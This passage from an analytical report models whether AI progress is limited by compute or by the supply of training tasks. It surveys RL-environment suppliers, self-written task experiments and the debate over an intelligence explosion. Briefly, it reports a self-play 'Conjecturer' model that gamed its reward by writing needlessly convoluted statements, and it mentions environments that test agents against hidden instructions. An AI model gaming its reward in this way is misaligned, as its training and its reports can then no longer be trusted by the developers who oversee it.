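Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from 27 yearly observations of how much compute and labor OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, so if wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, its ratio of compute to staff should rise by σ percent. Their estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes.

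Their other version of the model replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its best models. This number is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used to train those models. With this change, the estimate of σ is −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

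The two versions disagree because they measure different prices. One uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. The other uses the price of an experiment near the size of the companies' best models. That price rose relative to wages because the models grew so quickly. In this version, companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, which suggests that staff couldn't replace it.

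The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only one report of how a company divided its compute, which put OpenAI's 2024 research spending at a third of its training spending, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the estimate of σ mostly reflects how little staff numbers varied with relative prices after controlling for training compute.

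The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that, for the same company and year, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs. Some of the disagreement may come from different definitions of training. An error in the ratio wouldn't bias σ if the ratio had stayed constant, but it would if the ratio had changed along with prices.

When Whitfill and Wu first posted the results, they said they would pick the second version if they had to choose, because if the first were right, adding training compute shouldn't have changed its estimate. The later paper doesn't choose between the two and notes that the first version has better data.

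Even if large experiments are essential, a lab might need fewer of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion? (2026)* lists ways around a compute bottleneck, including better extrapolation from small experiments, software that reduces the compute each experiment needs, and advances that need no experiments. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's first post argued that if an AI doubles the efficiency of its software, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu replied that the argument fails in their second version if the lab uses the better software to train larger models, because experiments near the size of those models then need more compute. The lab could avoid this by keeping its best models at a fixed level of capability for a while.

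The effects of better algorithms and more compute are also hard to separate in past data, because companies improved their algorithms and added compute at the same time. Some algorithms are valuable mainly at large scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings large gains when training compute is high and relatively small gains when it is low. The formula g = A·f(C) assumes that a better algorithm multiplies capability by the same factor at every scale. If many of the best ideas resemble the transformer, a lab with fixed compute would gain less from its AI researchers than the historical record suggests.

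## What happens if people and robots keep adding tasks?

Demski pointed out in 2023 that engineers usually change a task suite once a model has solved it. If people or robots keep adding harder tasks, the suite ceiling S rises. In the simplified model, capability catches up with the ceiling and then rises with it, so in the long run the supply of tasks determines how fast the AI improves.

### A ceiling that rises steadily

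Suppose the ceiling rises by σ points a year (σ no longer stands for the elasticity of substitution):

dg/dt = r·g·(1 − g/S), with S = S₀ + σt.

At first, capability grows almost exponentially and the ceiling only linearly, so capability catches up. From then on it can't outpace the ceiling for long, because it would run out of unsolved tasks. It can't fall far behind either, because unsolved tasks would pile up and speed up its learning. It therefore settles at the ceiling's own speed. Setting dg/dt equal to σ and rearranging gives

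S − g = (σ/r) · (S/g).

As both numbers grow, S/g approaches 1 and the gap approaches σ/r. With σ = 4 and r = 1, capability ends up about four points below the ceiling. The table uses those values and starts, as before, with a capability of 1 and a ceiling of 100.

| Year | Ceiling S | Capability g | Gap | Capability if S stays at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 65 | 55 | 60 |
| 10 | 140 | 135 | 5.0 | 99.6 |
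| 20 | 180 | 176 | 4.1 | 100 |
| 50 | 300 | 296 | 4.1 | 100 |

The new tasks make little difference for the first five years, but after 20 years they account for nearly half of the system's capability. Doubling the improvement rate r would raise capability in year 20 only from 176 to 178, while doubling σ would raise it to 252. If people stopped adding tasks in year 20, the system would gain only about four more points.

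The result changes if the ceiling rises exponentially at a rate s. Capability's long-run growth rate is then the smaller of r and s. When s is below r, capability settles at a fixed fraction of the ceiling, 1 − s/r. With r = 1 and s = 0.4, the share of the suite that the system has solved settles at 60%. When s is above r, capability grows at nearly its full rate r but never catches up with the ceiling.

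In all these cases, no matter how many tasks are added, they raise the ceiling S only if some are harder than the hardest ones already in the suite.

### Exams, games and robots

In the scenario described in the 2024 forum comment, people start by filling the suite with everything they know how to grade, such as video games and exams in every college subject. They can keep adding tasks, but the commenter expected this to help less and less, since the system would already have taken every test that people could supply.

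After that, new training situations come from robots at work. In an example from the 2023 discussion, a factory robot runs into some chewing gum and records the obstacle. The simulator then adds chewing gum to its objects, and later systems have to practice with it. The 2024 commenter valued such data because the real world has no incorrect answer keys, so a robot that fails at a possible task needs better skills.

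The number of robots, R, grows exponentially from its starting value R₀:

R = R₀ · e^(t/τ).

The commenter and Kokotajlo estimated τ at two to three years, which means the number of robots doubles every 1.4 to 2.1 years. The commenter doubted that τ could be much lower, because the robots have to copy the whole industrial chain that produces them. That chain includes mines, steelworks, power plants and chip factories, and the part that takes longest to copy limits how fast the rest can grow.

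The supply of new situations grows only with the logarithm of the number of robots, because robots run into common problems early and rare ones late. We can write this as

S = S_h + b · ln(R/R₀),

where S_h is the ceiling of the suite that people wrote and b determines how much the robots add. Since ln(R/R₀) equals t/τ, this becomes

S = S_h + (b/τ) · t.

The exponential and the logarithm cancel, so the ceiling rises linearly, with σ = b/τ. Capability then rises linearly too, a constant distance below the ceiling. If b is 10 and τ is 2.5 years, σ is 4, as in the table. Over 25 years, the number of robots grows 22,000-fold while the ceiling rises from 100 to 200. A one-time doubling of the robots adds 6.9 points to the ceiling but doesn't change σ. To double σ, the robots' growth rate would have to double.

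The commenter later applied the logarithm to the number of real-world attempts instead of the number of robots. This makes no difference in the long run, because the total number of attempts grows exponentially at the same rate.

The robots also build chips, so compute grows exponentially and f(C) = log C grows linearly. Capability still grows linearly in the long run, because algorithm quality, A, stops rising whenever A·log C reaches the ceiling. A therefore eventually levels off, and capability then rises in step with log C.

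### Growth as the square of time

That result assumes that the system uses its growing compute to solve the training tasks. If the developer limits the compute for each training attempt but not for the finished system, algorithm quality alone determines when the tasks run out:

U = 1 − A/S, with S now measured on the scale of A.

The commenter's description fits this reading too, in which A follows the ceiling and rises linearly. Log C also rises linearly, so capability, g = A·log C, grows as the square of time in the long run.

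For example, suppose A starts at 2 and rises by 0.2 a year, while the base-ten logarithm of compute starts at 6 and rises by 0.17 a year, as it would with τ = 2.5. Capability rises from 12 to 31 after one decade, 57 after two and 90 after three. The gains get larger each decade, but the percentage growth rate falls. Capability doesn't explode under either reading, even though robots and chips both multiply exponentially.

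### New instruments and broken robots

Hobson questions the assumption that robots always find new problems along the same curve, because "every now and then, you get a new tool." A gene sequencer, for example, lets a medical robot detect DNA damage years earlier.

In the equation for S, an instrument that lets each robot find problems 100 times faster has the same effect as 100 times more robots. With b = 10, the ceiling jumps by 46 points, which would otherwise take more than 11 years. Capability closes most of that gap within about three years. One such instrument per decade would more than double the average value of σ. Growth would still be roughly linear over many decades, but it would come in bursts that a forecaster could not predict from the years between them. If better AI made the instruments arrive faster and faster, task supply would depend on capability, and the linear result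 would no longer hold.

Hobson also doubted that the number of robots would grow exponentially. The commenter had remarked that people still do the maintenance in automated chip factories. Hobson replied that human repair workers would then be the weak link, and the robots would be "sitting around broken". If the number of robots stopped growing, ln R would stop growing too, and the task suite would again have a fixed ceiling. The commenter answered that most repair is a simple procedure of testing modules and swapping the faulty one, but admitted that the physical steps, such as removing a hard-to-reach screw, had been a bottleneck for 60 years.

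Robots were not yet a major source of tasks in 2026. Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* describes robotics as "science rich and data poor". Language models could learn from the web, which Vedder calls a "Novelty Pump" because almost every new page contained something the model had not seen. Robotics has no comparable stock of data. People can correct a robot's mistakes by hand, but Vedder considers it untenable to do this for every new task. He expects robots to learn instead through reinforcement learning in conventional simulators built to match real places. The commenter's plan is similar, but with neural networks as the simulators.

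### The people who write tasks

The commenter expected people to run out of useful tests early on. Instead, writing tasks for AI became an industry. Barber and Denain describe four kinds of supplier:

- Specialized startups build environments for software, finance and other fields.
- Companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing, which used to sell mainly data labeled by people, now sell environments too.
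- AI developers have their own teams, which avoid the suppliers' markup and keep training priorities secret.
- Software companies such as Benchling, which makes tools for biologists, have formed partnerships with AI developers and probably help to build environments around their own products.

Bespoke Labs, one of the startups, raised $40 million in July 2026, partly from people who work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

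In a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, divided the environments his company builds into a world, apps and tasks. In a legal example, lawyers from large firms write a scenario based on a real case and outline all the emails, messages and files that would go with it. AI models help write these documents, which Mercor loads into imitations of office software. One task is to work out an oil tanker company's maximum liability under a particular law. The lawyers also write the rubric that the grader uses to score the answer.

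*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), a paper from Tencent and Fudan University, presents 16,665 tasks across 40 professional fields. The average workspace has 42 files, the average rubric has 22 items, and an AI agent takes about 32 steps to finish. Experts described how they work, such as how a teacher marks a test and groups the students' errors. Software then found real files to match and wrote the tasks, because the researchers considered it too expensive to build so many environments by hand.

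### Prices and volumes

The prices vary widely:

| Item | Typical price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
| Imitation of a website | about $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Detailed imitation of a product like Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought hundreds of imitation websites to develop ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser, and such sites can be reused for later models. In the growth model, reused tasks help only while the newer models still fail some of them. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

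The compute for training on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, which comes to $480 per training run. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400. Mechanize concludes that developers should pay for better tasks, but it builds environments and would benefit if they did.

Developers still spend much less on tasks than on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report from September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. They compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. Task spending may have grown quickly since then. Foody said some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month from Mercor. At $2,000 each, a price he mentioned for legal tasks, one such customer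 would spend $1.2 billion a year.

Foody also reported that Mercor's experts worked 2.5 million hours in the second quarter, roughly what 5,000 full-time employees would work. At ten hours per task, that would be enough time to write 250,000 tasks. These are a supplier's own figures from a sales-oriented talk, but they suggest people can still write far more tasks than the 2024 commenter expected.

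Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, describes about 365,000 tasks that anyone can use. The company converted them from 23 existing collections into a common format, so a developer can train on all of them with the same software. About 198,000 involve software engineering, 137,600 searching for information, and 28,600 using a command line. Reflection's private suite for Beam was nearly three times as large as the full set.

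Many of the software tasks are by-products of work that people did for other reasons. SWE-rebench V2 continually turns recent changes to public code into tasks, so its supply grows as long as programmers keep publishing bug fixes. The largest collection, SWE-smith, inserts bugs into working programs.

The total of 365,000 tasks overstates how many are ready for training. Prime Intellect checked several collections by running each task's tests on the reference solution, where they should pass, and on the unrepaired program, where they should fail. Only 6,275 of the 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench V2 remained after these checks and other filters, but the total still includes all 32,079. In another collection, R2E-Gym, 4,522 of 4,578 tasks passed.

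### How fast does the ceiling rise?

None of these figures measures σ directly, because they count tasks, while the growth model depends on how hard the hardest tasks are. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that the main obstacle to expansion was keeping quality high. They said finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work, including whether the experts had let an AI write the tasks.

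Harder tasks are also likely to cost more. In Foody's example, a task that needs ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500. He said developers mostly don't yet train agents on work that takes more than ten hours, and that suppliers need to start building tasks that would take a person 100 or 1,000 hours.

Suppose the cost of writing a task is proportional to how long a person would need to complete it. A budget that doubles every year can then pay for the same number of tasks each year, with each task twice as long as the year before. If we measure capability by the logarithm of task length, the ceiling rises linearly, just as it does with the robots. If we measure capability in hours, as METR does, the ceiling doubles every year. Real costs may rise more slowly than task length, since an expert can sometimes write a rubric for a long project without doing all of it.

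Experiments by He and colleagues partly test the logarithm in the robot equation. In their main test, each doubling of the number of tasks removed about 16% of the avoidable loss, so each doubling helped about 16% less than the one before, whereas a logarithm implies that every doubling helps equally. But their held-out tests stayed the same and scores can't exceed 100%, so the pattern of shrinking gains may not apply to a suite whose tasks keep getting harder.

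He and colleagues also used their fitted curves to calculate how a developer should spend a larger compute budget. With ten times as much compute, the best plan uses 2.2 times as many environments, 1.9 times as many tasks, 1.3 times as many attempts at each combination and a model 1.8 times as large. If this holds for the largest developers, the number of tasks can grow much more slowly than compute without becoming the main constraint, as long as enough of the new tasks come from new environments.

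## Can an AI avoid the limit by writing its own tasks?

The main objection to task-limited models, raised by Demski in 2023, is that an AI that can do an engineer's work could add harder tasks itself. He expected a slightly superhuman system to know enough about the world to set itself superhuman problems, just as people invent hard math problems and get better by working on them.

The LessWrong reader answered that such a system would be a tool and would design new tests only if asked. This is no obstacle in practice, because developers do ask: Reflection had AI agents build many of the environments for Beam. The reader's other point, that people can only write graders of limited sophistication, is harder to dismiss.

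### Problems that are easier to check than to solve

A grader can be less capable than the system it grades. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) presents 400 hand-built environments, some of which rely on this. One program makes a Sudoku puzzle by filling in a whole grid correctly and then erasing some of the cells. It can check any answer against the rules without knowing how to solve the puzzle. Another environment makes a calculus exercise by differentiating a function, and the model must work backward from the derivative. In a third, the model must find a route through a network that visits every point exactly once, which can take an enormous search, though the grader can check a route in one pass.

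Bigger grids, longer formulas and larger networks make these problems harder without any change to the grader. General-purpose checkers can even grade problems that are too hard for the people who built them. The Python interpreter can run a program that no person could follow, and Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, can verify proofs that its designers could never have found.

Few fields have a checker like that. In a more recent LessWrong exchange, one participant doubted that building environments is a single skill that transfers between fields, because somebody has to know the field to notice that a model is scoring well by exploiting a quirk of the environment. Another replied that posing a problem takes less understanding than solving it, as when a student reading a textbook notices confusions before being able to resolve them. An AI could turn each confusion into a training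 task, and solving those tasks would prepare it to notice new confusions. The first participant found this plausible but expected it to need a lot of compute.

### A ceiling that rises with capability

To add task writing to the simplified model, let the speed at which the suite ceiling rises depend on the AI's capability:

dg/dt = r·g·(1 − g/S),

dS/dt = h·g^γ.

The first equation is the same as before. In the second, h is the task-writing rate, and γ describes how strongly capability speeds up task writing. If γ is 0, the ceiling rises steadily regardless of the AI's capability, as it did when robots supplied the tasks. If γ is 1, an AI that is twice as capable raises the ceiling twice as fast. The 2024 forum comment has no equation like this, and the values of h and γ below are invented.

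The case γ = 1 has a simple solution. Let x = g/S be the solved share of the suite. Its growth rate is the growth rate of g minus that of S:

(dx/dt)/x = r·(1 − x) − h·x.

The share stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at x = r/(r + h). From then on, capability and the ceiling both grow exponentially at the rate

r·(1 − x) = r·h/(r + h).

| r | h | Share of suite solved | Growth per year | Doubling time |
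|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 1.4 years |

Doubling the improvement rate r raises growth only from 33% to 40%, while doubling the task-writing rate h raises it to 50%, because the doubling time is the sum (ln 2)/r + (ln 2)/h. In the first row, learning accounts for 0.7 years of that time and task writing for 1.4, so speeding up task writing saves more. Capability can't keep growing faster than h, however fast the AI learns.

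If capability starts at 1 and the ceiling at 100, as in the earlier examples, the first row's system reaches a capability of 68 after five years, 460 after ten and 12,900 after twenty. With a fixed suite, it would reach 60 after five years and then level off at 100. The two systems are hard to tell apart for the first five years because the AI is still too weak to add much to the suite.

When γ is below 1, the ceiling can't sustain exponential growth. Capability catches up with it, and both then grow polynomially, roughly as t^(1/(1 − γ)). That is t for γ = 0, t^2 for γ = 0.5, and t^10 for γ = 0.9.

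When γ is above 1, the ceiling eventually grows faster than capability, so the unsolved share approaches 1 and the growth rate approaches r. The growth rate cannot exceed r, because the factor (1 − g/S) is never more than 1. As long as r stays constant, capability therefore remains finite at every date, however good the AI gets at writing tasks.

The next table shows growth per year for three values of γ, once the starting point no longer matters. In each case r is 1, and h is chosen so that an AI with a capability of 100 raises the ceiling by 50 points a year.

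| γ | At capability 100 | At 10,000 | At 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1.5 | about 30% | about 80% | 97% |

At a capability of 100, the three systems grow at similar rates, so estimating γ would require measuring the growth rate at very different levels of capability.

Suppose next that improvement has the stronger feedback of hyperbolic growth, so that dg/dt is proportional to g^p with p above 1. If γ is 1, capability still ends up growing exponentially, because learning cannot take it past the ceiling and the ceiling never grows faster than h. Growth can keep accelerating toward infinity only if both p and γ are above 1, which means an AI would need increasing returns at writing tasks as well as at learning from them.

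### Models that write their own exercises

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained language models without any tasks from people. Each model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input for it. The Python interpreter runs the program twice and rejects it if it crashes or gives two different outputs. As the solver, the model then tries to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The process started from one program, which returns its input unchanged.

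The solver gets a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is 0 if s is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − s. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver only occasionally gets right, and none for tasks that would give no training signal. In effect, the model is rewarded for writing the hardest tasks that it can still learn from.

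The average score of a 7-billion-parameter coding model on coding and mathematics tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4 after it trained on tasks it wrote itself. The best comparable model trained on human-selected tasks scored 1.8 points lower. Most of the gain was in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 even though every training task was about code. Bigger models gained more, with increases of 5.7 points for 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tests similar to the training tasks, the smallest model seemed to level off, while the other two were still improving after 200 steps. The coupled equations would predict this pattern if a stronger model both learns faster and writes better tasks, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

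Each environment in *RLVE* can generate any number of problems, and it moves on to harder ones once the model gets 90% right at the hardest level so far. Zeng and colleagues started with a small model that had already leveled off after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of training on about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 GPU-hours on the same problems raised its average on six tests by 0.49 points, while only 1,100 GPU-hours in the new environments raised it by 3.37 points. The plateau was therefore at least partly due to the tasks.

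But people built all 400 of those environments. Zeng and colleagues had tried using leading language models to build environments, but found it hard to keep the quality up without human help. The models often struggled to design problems that are much easier to check than to solve, which is the skill Demski's objection relies on.

Several projects in 2026 automated more of the work. In *ReSyn* (2026), a language model starts from a few keywords and writes whole environments in Python, including the programs that generate the problems and check the answers. Training on these environments improved results on two collections of reasoning tests by 14% and 27% relative to the starting scores. *AutoGym* (2026) reverses the usual order by choosing a path to the solution before building the task, which ensures that a valid solution exists. Some of its tasks remain difficult for the best models. *Verifiable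 Environments Are LEGO Bricks* uses the answer from one environment as the input to another. If a program can compute both answers, it can also compute the answer to the combined task, so harder tasks don't need new graders.

Model-written environments still need checking. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) examines imitation websites and reports that only 48.6% of the tasks in the unchecked versions could be completed. Small models learned poorly from these versions because the websites caused many of the failures, and learned better after a verification step repaired the sites.

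### Where the gains end

Most of these experiments were short, and longer ones have often gone badly. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an earlier method, R-Zero, for ten rounds. R-Zero has a questioner and a solver but no interpreter, so it treats the solver's most common answer as the correct one. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by the third round, then fell, ending 11.6 points below where it had started.

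The share of questions that made sense fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps only questions on which the solver's answers partly disagree, as a sign of suitable difficulty, but a question with no right answer also produces disagreement. Only 28% of the questions that passed this filter were valid. The questions also became repetitive, with three types making up 60% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalizes repetition, but it compares wording, so it sorted the most common type into 22 groups.

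Li and colleagues then trained the solver to recognize invalid questions and used a copy of the original model to compare each new question with eight others. With these two checks, the model was 5.75 points above its starting score after ten rounds, its best result so far. But the system still relied on a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which had labeled the examples used to teach the solver to spot invalid questions.

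Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested a setup similar to *Absolute Zero* with and without the rule that a program must run and give the same output twice. With the rule, the model's accuracy at predicting what programs print rose from 14% to about 70%, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreement among its own answers. Without it, the training pool filled with programs whose outputs were unpredictable, so getting these tasks right depended partly on luck. Accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward came from the interpreter.

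The rule prevented a collapse, but the model still plateaued. It learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still finding new problems. It then learned more slowly by going back over old problems until step 440, when it stopped improving. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Letting in some of the rejected programs made the results worse. Pu and colleagues call the plateau a "proposer-capacity ceiling" and suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

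In the coupled equations, such a plateau means that h is not constant. The model had become much better at solving problems, yet it added almost nothing to the suite. One reason may be that the same small model both proposes and solves the problems, so its proposals can draw only on the kinds of program it already knows.

The number of useful rounds varies between projects. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), a model learned to answer questions with a search engine by writing its own questions. It made most of its progress early, and training beyond about the second round brought little or no improvement. Gains lasted longer in *MM-Zero* (2026), where models create their own images and questions about them. An 8-billion-parameter model went from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and average accuracy was still rising after two more. But five rounds are few, and R-Zero also looked successful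 after three.

The longest of these experiments fits the growth model best. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the "solver", to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, a second copy of the model, the "Conjecturer", wrote an easier related one. When the Conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, it learned to write needlessly complicated statements. More than 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or". A third copy, the "Guide", prevented this by scoring each statement for relevance and clarity.

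After 200 rounds, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a model almost 100 times its size could prove with four attempts at each. Bailey and colleagues fitted the same kind of S-curve that Khatri and colleagues used, and its ceiling was 7% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning. There was still a ceiling, and the target theorems never changed. The model's own tasks filled gaps in difficulty between what it could prove and what it couldn't, which let it prove more of the theorems in a suite that people had chosen. To raise the limit set by that suite, the system would also have had to pick new targets.

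### What a closed loop cannot supply

Some formal results seem to rule out unlimited self-training. The simplest concerns a model that trains to imitate its own answers. The best imitation of a model's output is the model itself, so with unlimited data nothing changes. With limited data, the model can get worse. If it gives some unusual answer once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of missing it, and the next version has no example to learn from. Over many rounds, rare answers disappear. According to Chen and colleagues, Zenil generalizes this to claim that the system degenerates if the share of information from outside the loop shrinks to zero.

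This does not apply directly to *Absolute Zero* or to the theorem prover. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that self-improvement has limits of this kind, but says that the analysis changes once tools, formal rules or feedback from an environment are added to the loop. Each time the model predicts an output wrongly, the result from the Python interpreter gives it information it didn't have. A loop with such a checker receives new information on every attempt, even though no person writes any tasks.

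But the checker limits what the model can learn. An interpreter can check what a program does, but not how a patient will respond to a drug or whether a contract will hold up in court. Chen and colleagues cite a position paper by Schaul that gives three conditions under which a closed system could master any ability: the feedback must be informative and match the goal, the experience must be broad enough, and the system must have enough capacity. Invalid questions violate the first condition, and repetitive ones violate the second. The smallest *Absolute Zero* model may have plateaued because it had too little capacity, the third condition.

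A little outside information can have a large effect on models that revise their own work. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. With no outside check, the amount of change fell by 55% as the models increasingly just reworded their work. A single verification step in the third round was enough to get them making larger changes again. Nobody has worked out how much outside information a loop needs to keep improving, which Chen and colleagues list as the field's first open problem.

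In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) model the course of self-training with equations based on the difference between how well a model solves problems and how well it judges solutions. Fitting the equations to experimental results gives an estimate of the capability at which self-training will stop improving the model. They also found that a limited amount of outside data helps about equally whenever it is added. If this holds, a developer with a few expert-written tasks would lose little by saving them until the model's own tasks stop helping.

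### Would a shortage of data stop the acceleration?

The debate about much more capable systems usually concerns training data in general, including tasks. In *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026), Tom Davidson argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it from accelerating. He considers a software-driven explosion, in which AI systems do AI research in a data center whose hardware barely changes. Better software gets the same capability from less compute and less data, so he does not think the process needs a growing quantity of data.

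Davidson does expect data quality to be a problem. Developers currently improve their data by drawing on what people know, for example by paying experts to demonstrate their work or by having a model rebuild software that people wrote. Above human level, AI can no longer rely on human knowledge and has to make better data than any that exists. Davidson thinks it can, partly because hard problems are easier to construct and check than to solve.

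The second problem is what he calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs, as well as the paper that introduced it. If an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so the AI may understand its own invention less well than it understands older techniques. It could write the material itself, but that takes time and compute. Davidson would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the length of the explosion.

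His main argument for continued acceleration is that losing human data makes every step harder by about the same factor, so if each step would have been shorter than the last with that data, it still will be without it. The next table tests this with invented numbers. Without this handicap, the first step takes 12 months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before.

| Step | No handicap | 50% longer at every step | Handicap grows at every step |
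|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 months | 18.0 months | 18.0 months |
| 2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 5.9 | 8.8 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 20.8 |

In the third column, the handicap is constant and the steps keep getting shorter, as Davidson says. In the last column, the handicap also starts at 1.5 but is multiplied by 1.5 at each step, and progress slows down. If each step would take a fraction q of the previous step's time with a constant handicap, and the handicap instead grows by a factor m per step, progress accelerates only if q·m is below 1. The handicap doesn't have to be exactly constant, but with q = 0.7 it must grow by less than about 43% per step for progress to accelerate.

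A constant handicap lowers h in the coupled equations and leaves γ unchanged. With r = 1 and γ = 1, halving h from 0.5 to 0.25 cuts growth from 33% to 20% a year, but growth stays exponential. A handicap that increases with capability lowers γ. If it grows as the square root of capability, γ falls from 1 to 0.5, and growth becomes quadratic instead of exponential.

Experiments with self-written tasks give some reason to doubt that the handicap is constant. R-Zero had to generate 1.3 questions for every valid one in the first round and 2.5 in the fifth. In the experiment by Pu and colleagues, the number of proposals per accepted task rose above 100. However, these were small models using the same method throughout. Davidson describes AI researchers that would notice such a problem and change the method, as Li and colleagues did.

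Hardware could also make the handicap grow. If tasks get longer at each stage and take twice as much computation per attempt, a data center of fixed size can run only half as many attempts, unless the software also becomes twice as efficient.

One piece of evidence for Davidson's view comes from the many areas where developers have already been getting close to the best data that people can provide. If software progress in those areas hasn't slowed, which he thinks is plausible, reaching the limit probably has little effect.

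### Knowledge that isn't in the data center

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, contrasts Davidson's view with those of several skeptics. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, argues that AI research itself depends on skills people learn through experience, such as judging which experiments are worth running or managing enormous computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has done yet, so even better learning algorithms would have no data to learn it from.

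Reed considers what would happen if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work. He thinks that collecting enough recordings would take months, that the first attempt to train on them would fail, and that many small delays like these could add several years to the process. Davidson reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar calculation. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience of that job. He assumes that by then AI can learn as much from a year of experience as a person can, an assumption Reed doubts.

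Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for leading AI companies. He told Transformer that human expertise is the main bottleneck. His company needs people who are very good at tricking AI agents with hidden instructions, and the supply of such people is limited. He said that building environments too fast would "just produce slop". McIntyre has a commercial interest in making this argument because his company sells this expertise.

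The skeptics also see a circular problem in having AI write these tasks. A model can't write realistic tasks about a messy part of the world until it understands that part, which it can't do until it has trained on realistic data. This resembles the proposer that ran out of new programs, except that here there is no interpreter to correct the model's mistakes.

If the skeptics are right, the speed of task writing doesn't depend on capability alone. A simple model of this lets the ceiling rise at h·g or at a constant speed σ, whichever is smaller, with σ set by how fast real-world experience comes in. In the earlier example, with r = 1, h = 0.5 and a starting capability of 1, setting σ to 500 points a year makes growth exponential until capability reaches 1,000, a little after year 12. From then on, growth is linear because real-world experience limits it. In year 20, capability is about 4,800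 instead of 12,900.

The disagreement may differ between fields, since σ could be very high for programming and mathematics and low for medicine. The disagreement is mostly about timing. According to Transformer, both sides broadly accept that AI will eventually make the necessary discoveries, but one side thinks the world could begin to change within months of AI automating its own research, while the other expects this to take perhaps five or twenty years.

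### A threshold or a gradual change

Even if AI-written tasks can sustain growth, they may not cause a sudden jump. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, considers the claim that AI systems will soon cross a threshold at which they can build high-quality environments for themselves. He agrees that this feedback could make progress faster than exponential. But the effect should increase gradually, because AI can help people build mediocre environments before it can build good ones alone. In 2025, he saw little sign that this feedback had sped up progress yet.

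Greenblatt also argues that better environments are part of the existing trend. In this view, progress has always depended on advances that seemed enormous to the people making them, and it would have slowed without the latest ones. If so, past growth in capability already reflects a rise in the limit set by environments, and a forecaster who adds gains from AI-written tasks to the trend would count some progress twice.

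He guessed that a person needs a few days to make a good new class of environments. To do this mostly alone, an AI would therefore have to complete 24-hour tasks at least 80% of the time, which he expected in about three years, or around 2028. Reflection's use of agents under human direction fits his view that the change will be gradual. In the coupled equations, this would mean that h rises slowly as AI takes over more of the work.

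Greenblatt also expects methods of making training data to carry over to later models less well than other algorithmic advances.

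## What if the tasks are faulty or the skills do not transfer?

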